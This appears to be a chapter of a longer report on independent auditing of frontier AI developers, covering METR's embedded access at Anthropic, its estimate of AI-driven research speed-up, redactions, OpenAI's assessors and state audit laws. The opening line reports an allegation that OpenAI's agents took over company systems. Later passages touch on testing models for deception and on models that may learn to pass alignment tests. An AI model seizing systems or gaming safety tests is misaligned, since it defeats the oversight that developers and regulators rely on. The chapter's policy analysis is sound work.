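California alleges that OpenAI's agents took over some of the company's systems, where only its staff could have noticed. At Anthropic, a few outsiders now work alongside the staff. In October 2026 the company gave six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access to its internal systems, and in November METR published a report that disagreed with Anthropic's account of its progress. Both the access and the publication depended on Anthropic's consent. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

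### Six evaluators in the building

The six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company lets outsiders read unpublished safety material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators who know how a test can go wrong, own no shares in the company, and don't depend on it for money.

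Anthropic can't veto what the six evaluators publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive details. Its earlier terms were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from the company's internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

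METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). AI companies do give METR free use of their models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. That is a much weaker tie than the fee PCA paid the auditor of its peanut plant, but losing the free use would still hurt METR.

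Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify many METR staff under the independence rules for accountants. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR.

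Gyges wrote in September, before the six had begun, and the November report weakens the first objection, since METR did publish something awkward for Anthropic. The last objection is the strongest, because Anthropic can send METR's six home whenever it wants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor home, and the Department of Agriculture's inspectors have legal authority to be in meat plants.

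### How METR measured the speed-up

Anthropic has said that its AI model, Claude, increasingly helps to build its successors. If that makes new models arrive sooner, regulators and safety researchers have less time to react, so the size of the speedup matters for safety as well as commercially. Customers can't test Anthropic's claims about the speedup, because the evidence includes models that the company hasn't released.

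METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Most of this period came before the October announcement. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models itself, but the access still exceeded METR's expectations.

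The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR plotted each model's score against a date and compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope after. For models that never went on sale, one useful date was the day most employees could start using them. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, for example, progress on this measure is 1.9 times as fast.

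The result depends heavily on how METR did the calculation:

| Analysis | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

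The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include or from assuming the relative difficulty of the benchmark questions. METR thought most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about as well as its main analysis, so the second row is a better guide to the uncertainty than the first.

Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

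METR then had to estimate how much of the change came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. It thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though it called that figure a rough and uncertain guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

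Staff also said in informal emoji polls on Slack that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, the company as a whole speeds up by much less, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

These findings all concern well-specified tasks with answers a computer can check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it's unclear how far they carry over to more complex work.

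### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) adds that the company had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that its models now scored too high for the tests to show further gains.

METR had also read the private version. In it, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate at just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

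Because 1.97 is less than two, the public sentence may have been literally true. Suppose a snack company prints "under 200 calories" on a bar, its own tests average 197, and its scientists have written in a memo that the true figure may well be over 200. The bar would pass a laboratory test, but the label is misleading because of the memo, which shoppers never see.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger report, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

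Anthropic wrote that threshold itself, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the July 2026 wording. To meet the threshold, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause has to be plausibly AI rather than, say, more computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has met it.

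Some of the disagreement may be about what "twice as fast" means. METR compared today's pace with the pace before October 2025. In Benzinga's account of the August report, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be now without AI. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2, and AI makes the work about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). Someone could accept all of METR's figures and still say "not yet by a factor of 2" about the second comparison. The food rules avoid this sort of argument by fixing the method and the reference value in advance.

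Anthropic also changed its position. In the week of METR's report, the company wrote in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. It's not public whether METR's report contributed to the change. But a buyer of the shares could sue much more easily over a false statement in that filing than over one in a risk report.

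### Why this kind of correction is rare

Outsiders have corrected AI developers before, as when Epoch AI reran a math benchmark on a model that anyone could buy. Nobody could have done that in METR's case, because the evidence was in a private report and the records of unreleased models. METR needed the report, people who could interpret the data, and the freedom to publish a disagreement.

METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating research. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. So a developer can correct a risk report under outside pressure, much as a food company can reprint a label.

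The November correction was slower. About 12 weeks passed between the August report and METR's review, and by then the 15 July models were no longer the newest inside the company.

A much simpler check, comparing the public sentence with the private one, would have found part of the problem. It takes careful reading but no knowledge of benchmarks. SB 53 makes developers keep the full versions of documents they redact, so a lawyer in the Attorney General's office could ask for both versions and compare them. The developer might still argue that the public wording was a reasonable summary made in good faith, but the state would at least have both sentences.

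### What the redactions cost readers

Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the purpose was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

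Readers still have the benchmark analysis, so they can argue about whether 1.9 or 1.4 is the better figure. But Cotra reports that METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the speed-up were redacted. Those reasons are what matter for Anthropic's threshold, because a company that sped up by hiring well would not have crossed it.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them because the information had commercial value and could help rivals speed up. I find this reason respectable, since helping rivals speed up would increase the danger the report was meant to measure. METR didn't endorse the reason, and noted that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

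Redaction can also bias the published evidence. A company with ten pieces of evidence, five pointing each way, could release only the five that suit it, all of them accurate. To guard against this, METR included a table listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret information. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but no other expert outside Anthropic can examine it.

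Newmaster's study of herbal supplements lost credibility partly because other scientists could examine his DNA records. If Anthropic's evidence can't be made public, a second evaluator could read it under the same confidentiality terms and publish whether it agreed with the first.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that tries to work out what happens inside models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

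The two companies' terms differ mainly in what the outsider sees and what the company can do to the result:

| Arrangement | What the outsider can see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of one section of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | Veto, and redaction of any part |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic's speed-up | Internal data and interviews, with some requests open to refusal | Redaction of anything not public |
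| METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic | Nearly what the company's risk team sees | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More control than over METR |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

OpenAI uses several assessors, so Apollo might catch something METR misses, whereas Anthropic has given its deepest access to one organisation. But an assessor's scope can exclude the problem. Someone hired to study deception might never see the security reviews of a test environment, which California would need for its case over the Hugging Face break-in.

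A request to delay publication can also matter, because an assessor that agrees to wait three months may publish after customers have moved to the next model. The effect depends on how often OpenAI asks and whether an assessor that wants to be invited back feels able to refuse.

Evaluators' financial ties can also make their independence hard to judge. Anthropic was an investor in Goodfire in 2025, so a firm partly owned by one of OpenAI's main rivals is now assessing OpenAI. Anthropic's own evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that partners with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. Neither tie proves bias, and any bias in Goodfire's case would make it harsher on OpenAI, but readers of these firms' reports ought to know about both ties.

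### Four levels of audit

"Outside evaluation" can mean anything from spending a few hours testing a chatbot to working inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale, the AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell which kind they are getting. Miles Brundage, who led the work, used to advise OpenAI on policy and now runs a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. The paper defines an audit as an outsider checking a developer's practices and its safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to private information.

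The levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4. As they rise, the auditor takes less on trust and stays longer. The first two columns below simplify the paper's scheme, and the last applies it to cases from food and AI:

| Level | Access and effort | What it could probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, with some outside testing and heavy reliance on what the company hands over | A wrong claim about a model the auditor can test, such as the refusals that SecureBio found missing from an early GPT-6.2 Astra |
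| AAL-2 | A longer audit, with more internal documents and staff interviews, covering the company's practices as well as its models | A public report more reassuring than the private one, or a safeguard that the company promised and never built |
| AAL-3 | Much deeper access, with the auditor checking evidence at its source | A bad result that the company left out, or an internal use missing from its list |
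| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception, strong enough to support a treaty between countries | Forged records or a hidden model |

Most outside testing of AI today is at about the first level, AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The top two levels need methods that nobody has fully worked out, such as ways to confirm that a company has declared all of its large training runs.

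METR's November assessment seems to me to reach AAL-2, but only on one narrow subject. METR used private documents, data and interviews, but Anthropic chose which of its requests to grant. METR therefore couldn't have ruled out a determined attempt to mislead it, though there is no sign of one. Only the higher levels are meant to catch deception by a company like PCA, whose managers forged test certificates.

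An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, not what the auditor found. A developer could pass at AAL-1 and fail at AAL-3 on the same facts, so "independently audited" means little in an advertisement unless the advertisement also gives the level.

### Illinois requires an audit

Three states have frontier AI disclosure laws, and only Illinois requires developers to undergo audits. Its SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. Early versions of California's SB 53 included an audit requirement, but the legislature removed it. New York dropped its requirement in the March 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act.

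The duty falls on the developer. Unless the state builds something like the central pool in Gujarat, the developer will presumably choose and pay the auditor, as PCA did. Independence rules can stop a developer from hiring its own subsidiary, but not from hiring the most lenient qualified firm.

Suppose three auditors are available, and each has a 70 percent chance of catching a particular serious fault. If the state assigns one of them, the fault is missed 30 percent of the time. If the developer can sound out all three and hire one that would miss it, the fault is caught only when all three would have caught it, which has a probability of 0.7³, or about 34 percent. The fault is then missed about 66 percent of the time, even though every auditor is honest.

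How much of the audit the public sees will matter nearly as much. Buyers who saw only the Blakely score missed the mould and maintenance problems the auditors had recorded. For AI, the most useful details to publish would be the level of the audit, the claims the auditor checked, the requests the company refused, and any findings that rested on redacted evidence. METR published most of this voluntarily.

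An audit against the developer's own framework can also be no stricter than that framework. If a company has promised "appropriate safety mitigations", the auditor has to decide what that means, and the company can hire another auditor next year if it dislikes the interpretation.

The auditor has less to lose than the developer. SB 315's penalties are meant for developers, and the public can't sue under the act. An auditor that wrongly passed a developer would mainly risk its reputation, a dispute with its client, and any claims allowed under ordinary negligence or fraud law. Listed companies also choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 a federal board has inspected those auditors' work and can fine or bar them. Illinois could do something similar cheaply by having someone repeat a few of each auditor's checks.

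New York, by contrast, requires no audit. Its office can write rules and charges developers for its costs, so the state has the beginnings of a central pool that could pay for audits. No one has yet tested whether the office's powers include ordering them.

### California's registry and verification organisations

California has approached the auditors instead. SB 813 and AB 1405 set up verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors by 2029.

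Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. As introduced, the bill would have had the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI developers that volunteered. A certified developer would gain a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. Developers would choose among the approved organisations, which could lose that approval if they proved careless. The organisations would report to the state every year on how the system was working.

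The legal defence could attract developers that would otherwise refuse an audit. It also makes a bad certificate more harmful, because an AI developer with an undeserved certificate could avoid paying the people it had injured, whereas an undeserved seal helps a supplement maker sell more pills. Competition for customers would push the organisations towards leniency, as it may have done with food auditors, and the Attorney General would have to detect this leniency from a distance, with the small staff described earlier.

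AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers AI auditors in general, including those who check hiring software. Its 2025 text requires auditors to enrol with a state agency, which publishes the list and takes reports of misconduct that it can share with enforcers. The client still chooses and pays the auditor. Enrolment usefully identifies auditors, but it doesn't show that they do good work. The registry also creates a record, so repeated complaints about the same firm can be recognised.

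The first Illinois audits could therefore take place before California's registry has to exist.

### Cost, fragmentation and too few auditors

Developers and some policy analysts object that audits cost too much. METR's assessment allows a rough estimate of the cost. It took two and a half people just over 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, which is three and a half times my earlier guess of eight for checking one dangerous-capability claim. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year with overheads, the assessment cost around $230,000. An audit that covered each of the ten topics in a California safety framework in equal depth would take about 280 person-weeks and cost about $2.3 million. That is less than half a percent of $500 million, the minimum revenue for a "large" developer.

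These companies can afford the money, which is probably less than they spend on lawyers. Their researchers' time is harder to price, because each interview takes someone away from work the company values highly. The cost would be a greater burden for a smaller developer, but the Illinois duty applies only to large ones.

The second complaint is that a developer might have to satisfy one auditor for Illinois, another organisation for California and the AI Office in Brussels, each with its own forms. This is mostly a worry about the future, since only Illinois requires an audit today and the three state acts share most of their wording. A single audit could serve all three states if they agreed to accept it. But they might settle on the weakest version, and a developer would then need to satisfy only one lenient auditor for the whole country.

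I think the most serious objection is the shortage of auditors. Auditing twelve developers at the depth above would take 3,360 person-weeks a year, or about 70 specialists. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, put two and a half people on one subject at one company, and OpenAI now wants METR's time as well. There are enough accountants and consultants to fill the gap, but few of them know how to get the best performance out of a model, and many have AI companies as clients.

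One reply is to audit less. Rechecking three claims a year across the industry, chosen at random and announced late, would take 84 person-weeks at METR's rate, or about a year's work for two people. In Gujarat, repeating a random share of the readings helped make auditors' reports more accurate. Another reply is that a legal duty creates the profession, because few people will train as AI auditors until someone has to hire them. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between passing its act and the first year of audits.

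Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science, a problem better-trained auditors wouldn't solve. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that the model learned to pass it in training. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the test it described, but neither the auditor nor the company knows whether it was the right test.

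According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and tests others can repeat matter as well as access. Food laboratories had agreed methods for measuring fat before the law required companies to print the fat content on labels. AI audit laws have come before such methods, so auditors will have to develop them while already signing reports.
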